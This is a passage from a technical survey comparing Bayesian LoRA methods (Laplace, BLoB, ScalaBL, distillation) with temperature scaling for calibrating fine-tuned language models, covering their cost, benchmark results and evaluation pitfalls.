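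Neither the Jacobian nor an ordinary backward pass is large enough to explain the worst memory results. For four two-choice questions, as in the benchmark's memory test, a Jacobian for six million weights takes only 192 MB. In the ScalaBL paper, Laplace ran out of memory with Qwen2.5-32B while handling one question at a time on an 80 GB processor, with the model's weights compressed to 32 GB. Ordinary fine-tuning, which also needs a backward pass, fitted on the same processor with two questions at a time and 64 GB of weights.

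The rest of the memory use probably comes from the way the code computes derivatives. For example, differentiating several scores at once can require storing separate intermediate results for each score. For multiple-choice questions, a more memory-efficient implementation is therefore worth trying before ruling out Laplace.

### Predicting without the full Jacobian

Yang and colleagues give a formula that works through the adapter one layer at a time. Write the derivatives of score i with respect to the layer's weights as a matrix Gᵢ, with 4,096 rows and 8 columns. With the matrices C, K and M from the compressed Laplace covariance, the layer adds the following to the covariance between scores i and j:

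Λᵢⱼ = (1/λ) ⟨Gᵢ, Gⱼ⟩ − (1/λ²) vec(CᵀGᵢK)ᵀ M⁻¹ vec(CᵀGⱼK)

⟨Gᵢ, Gⱼ⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries, and vec lists a matrix's entries in a single column. CᵀGᵢK has only 80 entries. The code can add each layer's contribution and then discard that layer's derivatives, so for four options it holds about 0.5 MB of derivatives at a time instead of 96 MB. It never builds the covariance matrix of the weights.

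The formula can save even more memory when tuning λ on held-out questions. Yang and colleagues compute the Jacobian for the whole validation set in advance. Storing it in full for 991 OpenBookQA questions would take about 95 GB. It is enough to store ⟨Gᵢ, Gⱼ⟩ and CᵀGᵢK, which take about 160 MB, because they don't depend on λ.

With Laplace, the time per answer grows with the number of options. Only the gaps between the options' scores affect the probabilities, so a four-option question needs three backward passes, one for each gap from a reference option. Each backward pass takes roughly as long as a forward pass when most weights are frozen. With the initial forward pass included, Laplace should take about as long as four forward passes, which is less than averaging ten sampled adapters. In the benchmark, Laplace was indeed slower than a point estimate.

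For a whole vocabulary, working layer by layer solves the memory problem but still requires about 32,000 backward passes. Forward-mode differentiation avoids them. Given a random change δ to the adapter weights, drawn from the Laplace posterior, it computes the product Jδ by tracking how fast each intermediate result changes in the direction δ. One such pass gives the change in all 32,000 scores without forming J, but takes perhaps two or three times as long as an ordinary forward pass, so ten draws would take longer than running ten sampled adapters.

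### Ten draws take ten passes

BLoB, ScalaBL, Training-Free Bayesianization, dropout and ensembles all run the whole network once for each draw. In the benchmark, all were much slower than a point estimate, and none was significantly faster than the others. ScalaBL samples far fewer random numbers than BLoB, but this saves almost no time because computing with the frozen matrices takes nearly all of the runtime.

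Shi and colleagues measured 118 seconds for a point estimate and 1,114 seconds for ten draws on the same questions, or 9.4 times as long. Lin and colleagues report that Bayesian-LoRA takes 1.5 times as long as a point estimate with two draws and 2.8 times as long with four.

Peak memory does not grow with the number of draws if they run one after another, because each can reuse the memory of the last. Running them together is faster but takes more memory. *Calibrated Adaptation* reports that ten draws in one batch need about twice the memory of a single pass on Llama-2-7B. All the draws share the frozen weights, which keeps the increase well below tenfold.

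After ordinary fine-tuning, an engineer can add BA to W₀ once and serve the result as a single matrix, so the adapter adds no running time. Sampling rules this out because each draw has a different BA, and storing ten merged copies of a seven-billion-weight model would take 140 GB. Keeping the adapter separate adds little arithmetic (at rank 8, about 0.4% of the work of a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix), but the extra small operations still take some time.

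The passes take a long time when a program has to score many questions. In Samplawski and colleagues' active-learning test, scoring the unlabelled questions took longer than anything else, so they scored a random 1,000 in each round. With ten draws per question, they needed 10,000 passes to choose ten questions for labelling. Scoring their full pool of 10,000 questions would take about 100,000 passes per round.

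### Long answers

While a transformer writes an answer, it keeps the key and value vectors of all earlier tokens in an attention cache to avoid recomputing them. In Llama-2-7B, each token takes 32 layers × 2 vectors × 4,096 numbers × 2 bytes, or about 0.5 MB. A text of 2,000 tokens takes about 1 GB, and ten draws of the weights need about 10 GB. The draws can't even share the cache for the question, because each one changes the value vectors and everything computed from them.

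If the system only scores a finished text, it can run one draw at a time and discard each cache afterwards. If it uses the averaged probabilities to choose each new token, every draw has to process that token before any can move on to the next, so the system must hold all ten caches at once or repeat a great deal of work.

### Fewer random layers and fewer draws

The simplest way to speed up sampling is to put the randomness late in the network, so that all the draws share the earlier layers. If a fraction f of the network comes before the first random adapter, S draws take

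f + S(1 − f)

passes. With random adapters in only the last 8 of 32 layers, ten draws take 3.25 passes, and the attention caches of the first 24 layers can be shared too.

Shi and colleagues tested the extreme case, with noise in the last layer only:

| Llama-3.1-8B, six tasks combined | Time (seconds) | ECE (%) | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point estimate | 118 | 4.74 | 0.35 |
| Noise in all layers, 10 draws | 1,114 | 1.05 | 0.34 |
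| Noise in the last layer, 10 draws | 182 | 1.14 | 0.34 |
| Noise in the last layer, 100 draws | 924 | 0.92 | 0.33 |

With ten draws, limiting the noise to the last layer cut the time by 84% and barely changed the calibration. This result may not hold for badly overconfident adapters, for which last-layer Laplace often performed much worse than the all-layer version.

Taking fewer draws also reduces running time. *Calibrated Adaptation* finds that five are enough for selective prediction, where the model leaves the questions with the most uncertain answers unanswered. If the probability of an answer has a standard deviation of 0.2 between draws, the average has a standard error of 0.063 with ten draws and 0.089 with five. For many decisions, that difference is too small to justify doubling the time.

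Mutual information is more sensitive to the number of draws. With S draws, the estimate can't exceed log S, and it is too low on average when S is small. Anyone who relies on disagreement between draws should therefore check that the results hold with twice as many.

The fastest option is a single pass with the posterior mean, but it doesn't measure how much predictions differ across posterior samples. Bayesian-LoRA can merge its mean into the base weights, and Lin and colleagues report that this adds no time over ordinary LoRA. An application could use the merged model for most answers and draw samples only when it needs a confidence estimate. Zhang and colleagues found that DALorRA also remained competitive when it used a single pass, though averaging predictions over several samples could still improve accuracy.

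### Distilling the average into one model

Distillation trains a second model, the student, to reproduce the averaged predictions of the first in a single pass. For each question x, the sampled model supplies an averaged distribution p̄(y | x), and training minimizes

−Σ_y p̄(y | x) log p_student(y | x)

This loss is lowest when the student's probabilities equal the average. The student does not capture the disagreement between draws, since it learns (0.5, 0.5) whether two draws gave (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) or both gave (0.5, 0.5).

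*Toward Efficient Uncertainty in LLMs through Evidential Knowledge Distillation* (2025) addresses this with a student model that outputs a Dirichlet distribution over probability vectors. The distribution has one positive parameter αₖ per option, and the average probability of option k is αₖ/α₀, where α₀ is the sum of the parameters. A small α₀ means a wide spread around that average. Matching the mean and variance of the two disagreeing draws would require both parameters to be about 0.28. If the draws agreed on (0.5, 0.5), both parameters would be very large.

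On text-classification tasks, both kinds of student came close to their teachers in accuracy and uncertainty, and made predictions much faster. The Dirichlet students improved calibration and generalization more evenly. The tests did not cover open-ended text.

In *Dist2ill*, Zhao, Tsang and colleagues (2025) extend distillation to models that reason before they answer. They train a model to write several different lines of reasoning in one pass, and they train a small added module to predict the confidence that repeated sampling would have given. They report large improvements in ECE and NLL. The pass probably takes longer than writing a single answer, because it has to produce all the lines of reasoning.

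Distillation saves computation only if the student answers enough questions. Labelling 10,000 questions with ten draws each takes 100,000 passes. If the student saves nine passes per answer, it makes up for those passes after about 11,000 answers, not counting its own training. The student may also fail to be uncertain on unfamiliar questions where the original draws would disagree, because it has learned to imitate their disagreement only on the questions used for distillation.

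## Calibrating the outputs without a distribution over weights

Temperature scaling stores one extra number and adds no time per answer, so it is the main baseline for judging whether a distribution over weights is worth its cost. It takes the logits z of a trained model and divides them all by a temperature T before turning them into probabilities:

p(k | x) = exp(zₖ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

On a two-choice question where the logits differ by 4, the favoured answer gets a probability of 0.98 at temperature T = 1, 0.88 at T = 2 and 0.73 at T = 4. A temperature below 1 raises confidence. Dividing every logit by the same positive T never changes which one is largest, so accuracy stays the same. This T acts only on the output scores, unlike the temperature of a cold posterior, which changes the spread of the distribution over weights.

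### Fitting the temperature

Fitting T requires running the model once over held-out questions with known answers, then using the saved logits to find the T that gives the lowest NLL. If a model had a logit gap of 4 on every two-choice question but was right only 73% of the time, the best T would be about 4, because that brings its confidence down to 73%. Real gaps vary, so the fitted T is a compromise between questions.

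*The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) explains why the temperature T is easy to fit. The second derivative of the NLL with respect to 1/T is the average variance of the logits under the model's own probabilities. A variance is never negative, so the NLL is convex in 1/T, and any standard one-dimensional search will find the best value.

The exception is a model that answers every held-out question correctly, which can easily happen when there are only a dozen. The NLL then keeps falling as T approaches zero, so the fit pushes every answer towards full confidence. Mattei and Loureiro suggest forbidding temperatures below 1 or adding a little regularization.

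In 1958, the statistician David Cox used the same one-parameter model as temperature scaling to test whether yes/no forecasts were calibrated, and Guo and colleagues popularized the method for neural networks in 2017. Temperature scaling doesn't require logits, since raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to sum to one gives the same answer. An engineer can therefore also apply a temperature to the averaged prediction of ten sampled adapters.

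Matrix scaling is a more flexible version of temperature scaling that replaces z with Wz + b, where W is a matrix and b a vector. It has 20 parameters for four answer options and more than a billion for a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so it overfits more easily. It can also change the model's top answer. Mattei and Loureiro prove that temperature scaling is the only linear adjustment of the logits that never does this, so a more flexible method that keeps the top answer has to be nonlinear. One example is a small network that predicts a separate temperature for each question.

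### Questions with the same scores

Whatever its value, a single temperature gives the same confidence to two questions with the same logits. Suppose a model has a logit gap of 4 on two questions, one much like its training data and the other quite unlike it. A Laplace posterior might give the gap a variance of 0.5 on the first question and 16 on the second. The probit approximation then lowers the confidence from 0.98 to 0.97 on the first and to 0.81 on the second.

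In effect, the probit formula gives each question its own temperature, √(1 + πv/8), where v is the variance of the gap. In this example, the temperatures are 1.09 and 2.70. The formula never gives a temperature below 1, so on two-choice questions a linearized Laplace approximation can correct overconfidence but not underconfidence.

If the posterior is right about both questions and they are equally common, the best single temperature is about 1.9, which gives both a confidence of 0.89. The model is also right 89% of the time on average, so its ECE is zero, as with the posterior. The NLL is only 0.04 nats worse. But a clinic that can send only one of the two questions to a doctor would have no way to choose, because both have the same confidence.

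On two-choice questions, changing the temperature T never changes which answers look most doubtful, because confidence depends only on the gap between the two logits, and dividing every gap by T keeps the gaps in order. With more options, the order can change. Logits of 4, 0, 0 and 0 give a confidence of 0.95 at T = 1 and 0.71 at T = 2, while logits of 2.5, 0, −10 and −10 give 0.92 and 0.77. This reordering depends only on the pattern of the logits and doesn't measure how well the training data determined them.

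Temperature also affects entropy less predictably for text than for a single choice. Mattei and Loureiro show that raising the temperature T always increases the entropy of a single choice. But systems usually apply T to each token of a text separately, and the entropy of the whole text can then fall as T rises. In their two-token example, the first token is 1 with probability 0.51 and otherwise 0. The second token is almost a coin flip after a 1 and nearly certain after a 0. Raising T from 0.1 to 0.5 makes the first token less likely to be a 1, and the entropy of the pair falls from 1.077 to 1.053 nats.

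### Temperature scaling against Laplace

Yang and colleagues also fitted a temperature in the Llama-2-7B runs where they held out 20% of each training set to tune λ. The table gives the ECE in percent, then the NLL.

| Task | Ordinary fine-tuning | Temperature scaling | Laplace, last layer | Laplace, all layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winogrande-small | 30.8 / 2.75 | 12.8 / 0.68 | 11.6 / 0.68 | 7.8 / 0.66 |
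| ARC-Challenge | 26.1 / 1.64 | 4.6 / 0.90 | 5.6 / 0.94 | 7.5 / 0.86 |
| ARC-Easy | 8.9 / 0.54 | 4.7 / 0.43 | 4.2 / 0.44 | 3.4 / 0.41 |
| Winogrande-medium | 24.9 / 2.43 | 6.3 / 0.58 | 3.8 / 0.56 | 4.8 / 0.55 |
| OpenBookQA | 9.8 / 0.71 | 7.2 / 0.67 | 5.4 / 0.66 | 3.5 / 0.62 |
| BoolQ | 7.4 / 0.43 | 2.5 / 0.35 | 1.7 / 0.35 | 1.9 / 0.34 |

The all-layer Laplace approximation had the lowest NLL on every task, but it beat temperature scaling by only 0.01 to 0.05 nats. Temperature scaling, which fits a single number, achieved at least 85% of the Laplace approximation's reduction in NLL on five tasks and 44% on OpenBookQA. It also had the better ECE on ARC-Challenge. On Winogrande-small, both methods had a higher NLL than the 0.63 that a constant confidence equal to the model's accuracy would give.

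Lin and colleagues reprint these figures for temperature scaling and Laplace in their comparison, so the agreement between the two papers is not independent evidence. In their new test on MATH, a set of competition problems, temperature scaling did much worse. With Qwen2.5-14B, it lowered the NLL of the written solutions only from 2.165 to 1.96, while Laplace lowered it to 0.81 and their own Bayesian-LoRA to 0.513.

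The temperature in that paper may have been a poor fit, however. In a separate test on Wikipedia text, adding a temperature raised the validation NLL from 1.76 to 1.78. Choosing the temperature to minimize NLL on that set could not have raised it, because T = 1 would have left it at 1.76, so Lin and colleagues must have used other text or another criterion.

### The Bayesian Adaptation Gym

Samplawski and colleagues repeated the comparison with newer models and more methods. In the Bayesian Adaptation Gym, they put rank-8 adapters on five Qwen3 models, averaged ten draws for the sampling methods, and reported the mean of four random seeds. For temperature scaling, they fit T to the ordinary adapter's predictions on a labelled validation set. These are the results on OpenBookQA, again with the ECE in percent followed by the NLL:

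| Qwen3 model | Ordinary fine-tuning | Temperature scaling | BLoB | Training-Free Bayesianization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion weights | 20.9 / 1.213 | 5.6 / 0.782 | 5.2 / 0.741 | 11.0 / 0.909 |
| 1.7 billion | 10.5 / 0.637 | 4.2 / 0.506 | 4.6 / 0.506 | 4.7 / 0.535 |
| 4 billion | 7.3 / 0.613 | 3.9 / 0.292 | 3.4 / 0.294 | 5.0 / 0.429 |
| 8 billion | 5.6 / 0.350 | 3.3 / 0.221 | 3.3 / 0.217 | 4.1 / 0.268 |
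| 14 billion | 4.6 / 0.281 | 3.1 / 0.158 | 2.5 / 0.159 | 2.7 / 0.188 |

Temperature scaling had a lower NLL than Training-Free Bayesianization at every model size, and its NLL was within 0.004 nats of BLoB's on the four larger models. On the largest model, ScalaBL (0.134) and an ensemble of ten (0.131) had lower NLLs than temperature scaling. BLoB also had a lower NLL than temperature scaling on both ARC sets for every model except the largest.

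Samplawski and colleagues attribute the close results to low "headroom", meaning that fine-tuning barely improves the model. On ARC-Challenge, Qwen3-8B was right 91.2% of the time before fine-tuning and 91.8% after, a difference of about seven questions out of 1,172. (Another table in the paper puts accuracy after fine-tuning at 91.2%, which would mean no gain.) If the model has learned almost nothing from fine-tuning, a posterior over the adapter's weights has little uncertainty to capture. A method's score then depends mostly on how well it corrects the model's overall confidence, which temperature scaling can do.

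The argument is sensible, but the benchmark's results don't fit it well. If low headroom were the main reason for temperature scaling's success, Bayesian methods should outperform it on tasks where fine-tuning teaches the model a lot. The table compares NLLs on five tasks, using Qwen3-8B for text and Qwen3-VL-8B for images. SLAKE contains yes/no questions about medical scans, SRQA contains questions about which formula matches a plotted curve, and MathVerse contains illustrated mathematics problems.

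| Task | Accuracy before → after (%) | Ordinary fine-tuning | Temperature scaling | BLoB | ScalaBL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SRQA | 67.3 → 96.6 | 0.092 | 0.090 | 0.102 | 0.141 |
| Winogrande-small | 51.1 → 76.0 | 2.614 | 0.583 | 0.613 | 0.648 |
| SLAKE | 78.9 → 89.2 | 0.980 | 0.270 | 0.276 | 0.265 |
| MathVerse | 50.2 → 51.3 | 4.757 | 1.136 | 1.218 | 1.072 |
| ARC-Challenge | 91.2 → 91.8 | 0.833 | 0.277 | 0.258 | 0.264 |

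BLoB beat temperature scaling only on ARC-Challenge, the task with the least headroom. On SRQA, which has the most, training on 10,000 questions had already made the ordinary adapter well calibrated, so low headroom can't be the whole explanation. When the test questions come from the same source as the training questions, correcting the overall level of confidence seems to fix most of the miscalibration, whether or not the model has learned much.

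Samplawski and colleagues themselves advise anyone who mainly wants a well-calibrated classifier to collect a validation set and use temperature scaling. Defenders of Bayesian methods have replied that labels are scarce, that a temperature suits only the dataset it was fitted on, and that applying the same temperature to every question ignores differences between them.

### The cost of a validation set

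Laplace-LoRA needs no validation set, which Yang and colleagues present as an advantage when labels are scarce. The Bayesian Adaptation Gym doesn't test this advantage fairly, because it fits the temperature on extra labels without counting them against the method. Winogrande's validation set has 30,164 questions, 47 times as many as the small training set. Anyone with that many labels would train on most of them. The problem is much smaller on OpenBookQA, which has 500 validation questions and 4,957 training questions.

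The two experiments by Yang and colleagues allow a fairer comparison, in which both methods get the same labels. Laplace trains on all of them, while temperature scaling trains on 80% and uses the rest to fit T and decide when to stop training. Laplace then has the lower NLL on four of the six tasks, most clearly on Winogrande-small, the smallest set (0.60 against 0.68). Temperature scaling has the lower NLL on ARC-Easy (0.43 against 0.49) and Winogrande-medium (0.58 against 0.63). Each method has the lower ECE on three tasks.

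Saving labels is therefore an advantage when there are only a few hundred, provided that a good λ can be chosen from the training data. Marginal likelihood failed badly at choosing λ on RoBERTa-large. Someone short of labels can also use all of them for both training and temperature scaling, by training five adapters that each leave out a different fifth of the data and fitting T to the predictions each adapter makes on the fifth it never saw. The final adapter can then train on all the data. This takes five extra training runs, and T may come out slightly too high, because the five adapters had less data and are probably more overconfident than the final one.

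### Temperatures on other data

There is good evidence that a temperature fitted on one task may not work on another. *BALAR* (2026), which describes a system that asks questions and updates its probabilities for the possible answers, reports fitted temperatures for several models on two tasks. Every temperature was above 1 on one task and below 1 on the other, so using a temperature from either task would have made calibration worse on the other.

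Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, tested this on four chat models. They measured the ECE on multiple-choice questions after calibrating either on similar questions or on Alpaca, a general collection of instructions and answers. They also introduce CALM, which changes the model's weights during fine-tuning instead of rescaling its scores afterwards. The table shows the ECE in percent:

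| Model | No scaling | Temperature, similar data | Temperature, Alpaca | CALM, similar data | CALM, Alpaca |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B | 17.8 | 2.2 | 25.1 | 17.5 | 10.5 |
| Vicuna-7B | 5.8 | 2.9 | 9.5 | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 11.2 | 5.9 | 6.1 | 8.6 | 8.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 33.5 | 5.6 | 27.4 | 25.3 | 8.2 |

When fitted on similar data, temperature scaling worked well on all four models and beat CALM each time. When fitted on Alpaca, it left two models worse calibrated than no scaling and barely helped Mistral. Alpaca is a severe test because its answers are free text, so the format changes along with the subject.

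CALM gives every token in the vocabulary its own temperature and offset in the training loss. It trains the weights to fit the answers with these applied, while adjusting the temperatures and offsets to raise the entropy of the predictions on held-out questions. Entropy can be computed without labels, but raising it doesn't show when confidence is low enough. That may be why CALM did better on Llama and Mistral with Alpaca than with similar data. Jin and colleagues also chose each method's training settings by their ECE, which requires labels. Training with CALM on Alpaca cut Mistral's accuracy from 59.8% to 51.6%.

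Temperature scaling can fail even within a single dataset. In the Bayesian Adaptation Gym, it worsened the ECE and NLL on Winogrande-large for all five models, raising the smallest model's NLL from 0.700 to 0.750. With 30,164 validation questions, the failure can't be due to chance. These questions come from the part of the largest training set that the smaller sets leave out, and they may be easier than the test questions, which would make the fitted temperature too low.

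Jin and colleagues didn't test a distribution over weights, so their results don't show that one transfers better. A λ tuned on one dataset may not suit another either. When Yang and colleagues fitted λ and the temperature on OpenBookQA, Laplace had a lower ECE than temperature scaling on the similar ARC questions, but about the same ECE on law and health.

### What uncertainty about each question adds

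The example with two equal gaps shows that a posterior can capture information that a single temperature can't. A test of how much this helps in practice has to fit the overall confidence of both methods well, so that only the differences between questions remain. In Yang and colleagues' comparison with a validation set, which comes close to this, the posterior gained 0.01 to 0.05 nats. Part of that gain came from better answers, since Laplace raised accuracy on ARC-Challenge from 64.9% to 66.9%.

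The tests by Kuśmierczyk and colleagues on RoBERTa-large isolate the effect better. With 256 or more examples, Laplace had almost no advantage over the point estimate once both had a fitted temperature, so knowing which questions had uncertain scores helped very little on average.

A network that predicts a temperature for each question could in principle also treat questions differently, in a single pass and without a distribution over weights. But it has to learn from labelled examples which questions deserve less confidence, so it may be unreliable on kinds of questions that those examples don't include. A Laplace posterior gets its variances from the adapter's training data and the prior, without needing to see such questions first. Tests on familiar questions can't show whether this makes a difference, because most of those questions need about the same correction.

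## Testing where a distribution over weights helps

To show that a distribution over weights adds something that a temperature can't, a test needs unfamiliar questions as well as familiar ones, and baselines that already have the simpler fixes. A reasonable protocol is:

1. Compare the pretrained model with the ordinary fine-tuned one, and choose a task where fine-tuning clearly raises accuracy.
2. Use held-out questions to decide when to stop training the ordinary adapter, so that the baseline isn't overfitted.
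3. Test that adapter with and without a temperature, and count the labels used to fit the temperature.
4. Train every method with several random seeds.
5. Report accuracy and NLL beside the ECE.
6. Repeat the test on questions that differ from the training set.
7. Use the uncertainty to make a decision, such as which answers to send to a person, and measure the result.

The random seed matters most for overfitted baselines. When Samplawski and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on Winogrande-medium in the ordinary way, the NLL averaged 1.415 over four seeds with a standard deviation of 0.548, so a single run could easily have given 0.9 or 1.9. BLoB's standard deviation was only 0.008. The adapter's rank and the model family mattered less, as the main trends were the same at other ranks and with Gemma 3.

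Running more seeds doesn't make up for a small test set, because every run is tested on the same questions. With 500 questions, as in OpenBookQA, an accuracy of 92% has a standard error of 1.2 percentage points. The nine methods that Samplawski and colleagues tested on OpenBookQA with Qwen3-8B all had accuracies within 0.6 points of each other. Comparing two methods question by question removes some of this noise, since the same hard questions lower both scores.

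### How ECE misleads

The ECE depends on where the bin boundaries fall. Suppose half of a model's answers have a confidence of 0.93 and are all correct, while the other half have a confidence of 0.94 and are correct 87% of the time. With 15 equal-width bins, a boundary at 0.933 separates the two halves. Each half then has a gap of 0.07 between confidence and accuracy, so the ECE is 0.07. With ten bins, both halves fall in the bin from 0.9 to 1, where the average confidence and the average accuracy are both 0.935, so the ECE is zero.

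Errors can also cancel among answers with the same confidence. For example, a test might have equal numbers of questions about skin and drug doses. If a model gives every answer a confidence of 0.9 and gets all the skin questions right but only 80% of the dose questions, its ECE is zero even though it is overconfident about doses.

A model can even get a perfect ECE by always giving its average accuracy as its confidence. Suppose two models are both right on 70% of two-choice questions. The first always has a confidence of 0.7. The second has a confidence of 0.9 on half the questions, where it is right 90% of the time, and 0.5 on the other half, where it is guessing. Both have an ECE of zero, but the NLL is 0.611 for the first and 0.509 for the second. If a doctor can check half the answers and starts with the least confident ones, 10% of the unchecked answers are wrong with the second model,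 compared with 30% with the first.

Small test sets push the ECE up. In a bin with n answers and a true accuracy of p, the measured accuracy differs from p by about

√( 2p(1 − p) / (πn) )

on average. The ECE uses the absolute size of each gap, so these chance errors add up across bins. For a perfectly calibrated model whose confidences are spread evenly between 0.25 and 1, the expected ECE with 15 bins is about 0.03 on 1,172 questions, 0.08 on 225 and 0.11 on 100.

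Some published differences are therefore too small to interpret. In the benchmark by Samplawski and colleagues, MMStar, a set of questions about images, has 225 test questions. Temperature scaling had an ECE of 0.073 to 0.085 on it, about what a perfectly calibrated model would get on that many questions. One can estimate this floor for any model by repeatedly simulating which answers are right, using the model's own confidences, and computing the ECE each time.

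### How much training data there is

Samplawski and colleagues compared all the methods on the four nested Winogrande training sets. These are the NLLs for Qwen3-8B:

| Training questions | Ordinary fine-tuning | Temperature scaling | Laplace | BLoB | ScalaBL | Training-Free Bayesianization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 | 3.030 | 0.636 | 0.652 | 0.722 | 0.803 | 2.060 |
| 640 | 2.614 | 0.583 | 0.605 | 0.613 | 0.648 | 1.867 |
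| 2,558 | 1.415 | 0.516 | 0.466 | 0.439 | 0.438 | 0.993 |
| 10,234 | 0.362 | 0.369 | 0.338 | 0.356 | 0.390 | 0.361 |

They conclude that Bayesian methods are most useful when the training set is small. This holds relative to the plain point estimate, which all four Bayesian methods beat by a wide margin on the two smallest sets. But temperature scaling, helped by an unrealistically large validation set, had the lowest NLL on both.

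The methods rank differently by Brier score, which is less sensitive than NLL to a few very confident mistakes. BLoB had the best Brier score on the two smallest sets (0.390 with 160 questions, against 0.413 for temperature scaling), and it was more accurate, at 73.9% against 71.7%. So its higher NLL must come from a small number of very confident mistakes.

The ranking also depends on the size of the model. With Qwen3-14B, temperature scaling again had the lowest NLL on the two smallest sets, but with the three smaller models a Bayesian method did. For the two smallest models this means little, because the best NLLs were between 0.668 and 0.689, barely below the 0.693 that comes from giving each of two answers a probability of 50%. The result for Qwen3-4B is more convincing, because with 640 training questions BLoB had an NLL of 0.591, compared with 0.647 for temperature scaling.

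With 10,234 questions the differences had nearly disappeared, as expected from Bayes' rule. In the directions that the data determine well, the posterior's variance is about 64 times smaller than with 160 questions.

A logit gap of 3 gives a point estimate of 0.95 for the probability. If the gap has a variance of 8, averaging over it with the probit approximation lowers the probability to 0.81. If the variance is 64 times smaller, the averaged probability is 0.95, the same as the point estimate. The posterior stays as wide as the prior in directions that the training questions don't constrain, so the methods could still differ on other kinds of questions.

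However, most of the convergence came from improvement in the point estimate, and that improvement may be due as much to the larger sets being repeated less as to the extra data. The benchmark therefore doesn't show that narrowing posteriors caused the convergence.

### Questions from other subjects

Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on OpenBookQA and tested it on similar questions from ARC and on four subjects from MMLU, a large collection of exam questions. They ran the experiment twice. The first time, they used no validation set and tested the model after 5,000 training steps. The second time, they set aside 20% of the training data for validation and tested the checkpoint with the best validation accuracy. Each cell gives the ECE in percent, then the NLL.

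| Test questions | 5,000 steps: ordinary | 5,000 steps: Laplace | Best checkpoint: ordinary | Best checkpoint: temperature | Best checkpoint: Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 22.2 / 1.30 | 8.8 / 0.90 | 12.2 / 0.95 | 9.4 / 0.90 | 5.5 / 0.85 |
| Computer science | 34.2 / 1.90 | 15.8 / 1.35 | 22.0 / 1.40 | 16.4 / 1.31 | 14.5 / 1.26 |
| Engineering | 38.4 / 2.19 | 25.5 / 1.58 | 20.7 / 1.42 | 16.1 / 1.32 | 12.8 / 1.27 |
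| Law | 35.2 / 2.12 | 24.7 / 1.74 | 28.4 / 1.81 | 22.7 / 1.65 | 23.9 / 1.68 |
| Health | 34.2 / 2.09 | 17.9 / 1.50 | 23.2 / 1.48 | 17.4 / 1.36 | 17.6 / 1.35 |

After 5,000 steps, Laplace cut the ECE from 35.2% to 24.7% on law and from 34.2% to 17.9% on health. Its probabilities were still poor on engineering, law and health, where its NLL was higher than the 1.39 that guessing uniformly among four answers gives.

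Choosing a better checkpoint gave much of the same improvement without a distribution over weights. On health, the ordinary adapter at the best checkpoint had an NLL of 1.48, slightly better than Laplace after 5,000 steps, and on engineering it was clearly better (1.42 against 1.58). Adding a temperature then brought the ordinary adapter close to Laplace at the same checkpoint. On law, a Laplace approximation of the last layer alone had the lowest ECE and NLL (15.7% and 1.49), so including more of the weights didn't always help with unfamiliar questions.

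In 2026, Samplawski and colleagues repeated the experiment with five Qwen3 models and five subjects from a corrected version of MMLU. Temperature scaling, fitted on OpenBookQA, had the lowest NLL in 13 of the 25 model-subject pairs, including 11 of the 15 for the three largest models. With Qwen3-8B on physics, its NLL was 0.965, compared with 1.692 for ordinary fine-tuning, 0.992 for Laplace and 1.215 for BLoB. The clearest exception was biology, where ScalaBL had an NLL of 0.304 and temperature scaling 0.387.

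This temperature transferred well, although temperatures fitted on one task have failed badly on others. One likely reason is that both sets are multiple-choice questions on which the ordinary adapter is overconfident, so lowering its confidence helps on both. The ECEs from this experiment are hard to use because the reported accuracies imply that each subject has only 75 to 100 questions, and with so few questions even a perfectly calibrated model could have an ECE of about 0.1.

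### The same task in another form

Temperature scaling is less likely to help when the model is already well calibrated on familiar questions, because the fitted temperature will be close to 1. Samplawski and colleagues tested such a case with logic problems that they could present either as a circuit drawn in text characters or as a formula.

After fine-tuning on formulas, Qwen3-0.6B reached an accuracy of 84.8% on them, with an ECE of 0.031. On circuits, its accuracy fell to 62.5% and its ECE rose to 0.126. Temperature scaling barely changed the ECE (0.123), while BLoB reduced it to 0.079 and Training-Free Bayesianization to 0.033.

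The last result is less impressive than it looks, because the noise from Training-Free Bayesianization more than doubled the ECE on familiar formulas, to 0.069, and lowered accuracy by about two points on both kinds of problem. In the other direction, from circuits to formulas, accuracy hardly fell and no method helped much. The ECE was 0.092 for ordinary fine-tuning, 0.086 for BLoB and 0.134 for Laplace.

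### Noisy medical images

Samplawski and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B on SLAKE, the yes/no questions about medical scans, and added random noise to the test images. The standard deviation of the noise doubled repeatedly from 1 to 128, on a brightness scale from 0 to 255. They evaluated each of four trained models ten times because the noise differs from run to run.

Accuracy fell and the NLL rose for every method as the noise increased. At the highest noise level, the point estimates' wrong predictions still had low average entropy, while those of BLoB, ScalaBL, Training-Free Bayesianization and Laplace had much higher entropy. Temperature scaling was again competitive.

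High entropy on wrong answers is a weak test, because a method can achieve it by being uncertain about everything. A more useful test for a hospital is whether wrong answers have higher entropy than right ones on the same noisy scans. On yes/no questions, a temperature can't change which answers have the highest entropy, so this comparison would show whether the Bayesian methods add anything beyond lower confidence.

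### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Kuśmierczyk and colleagues measured this kind of ranking for inputs from another task. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-large to classify reviews as positive or negative, fitted a Laplace posterior, and used mutual information to separate the reviews from news stories. When they chose the prior precision with their matching method, the AUROC was between 0.79 and 0.81 at every training-set size. A model fine-tuned on news stories detected film reviews with an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.90.

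An AUROC of 0.8 would be of limited use. Suppose 50 of 1,000 inputs are unfamiliar, and the uncertainty scores of both groups follow Gaussians with the same spread. A threshold that flags 10% of the familiar inputs would produce 95 false alarms and catch only about 23 of the 50 unfamiliar inputs. News stories also look so different from reviews that a small text classifier could probably do better.

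The choice of λ affected detection and calibration differently. On the review tasks, validation search gave a better NLL than the matching method, but a worse AUROC in 30 of 34 runs. Validation search picks the λ that works best on familiar inputs, which provide little information about how wide the posterior should be on unfamiliar ones. Anyone who needs a detector should therefore test it on unfamiliar inputs.

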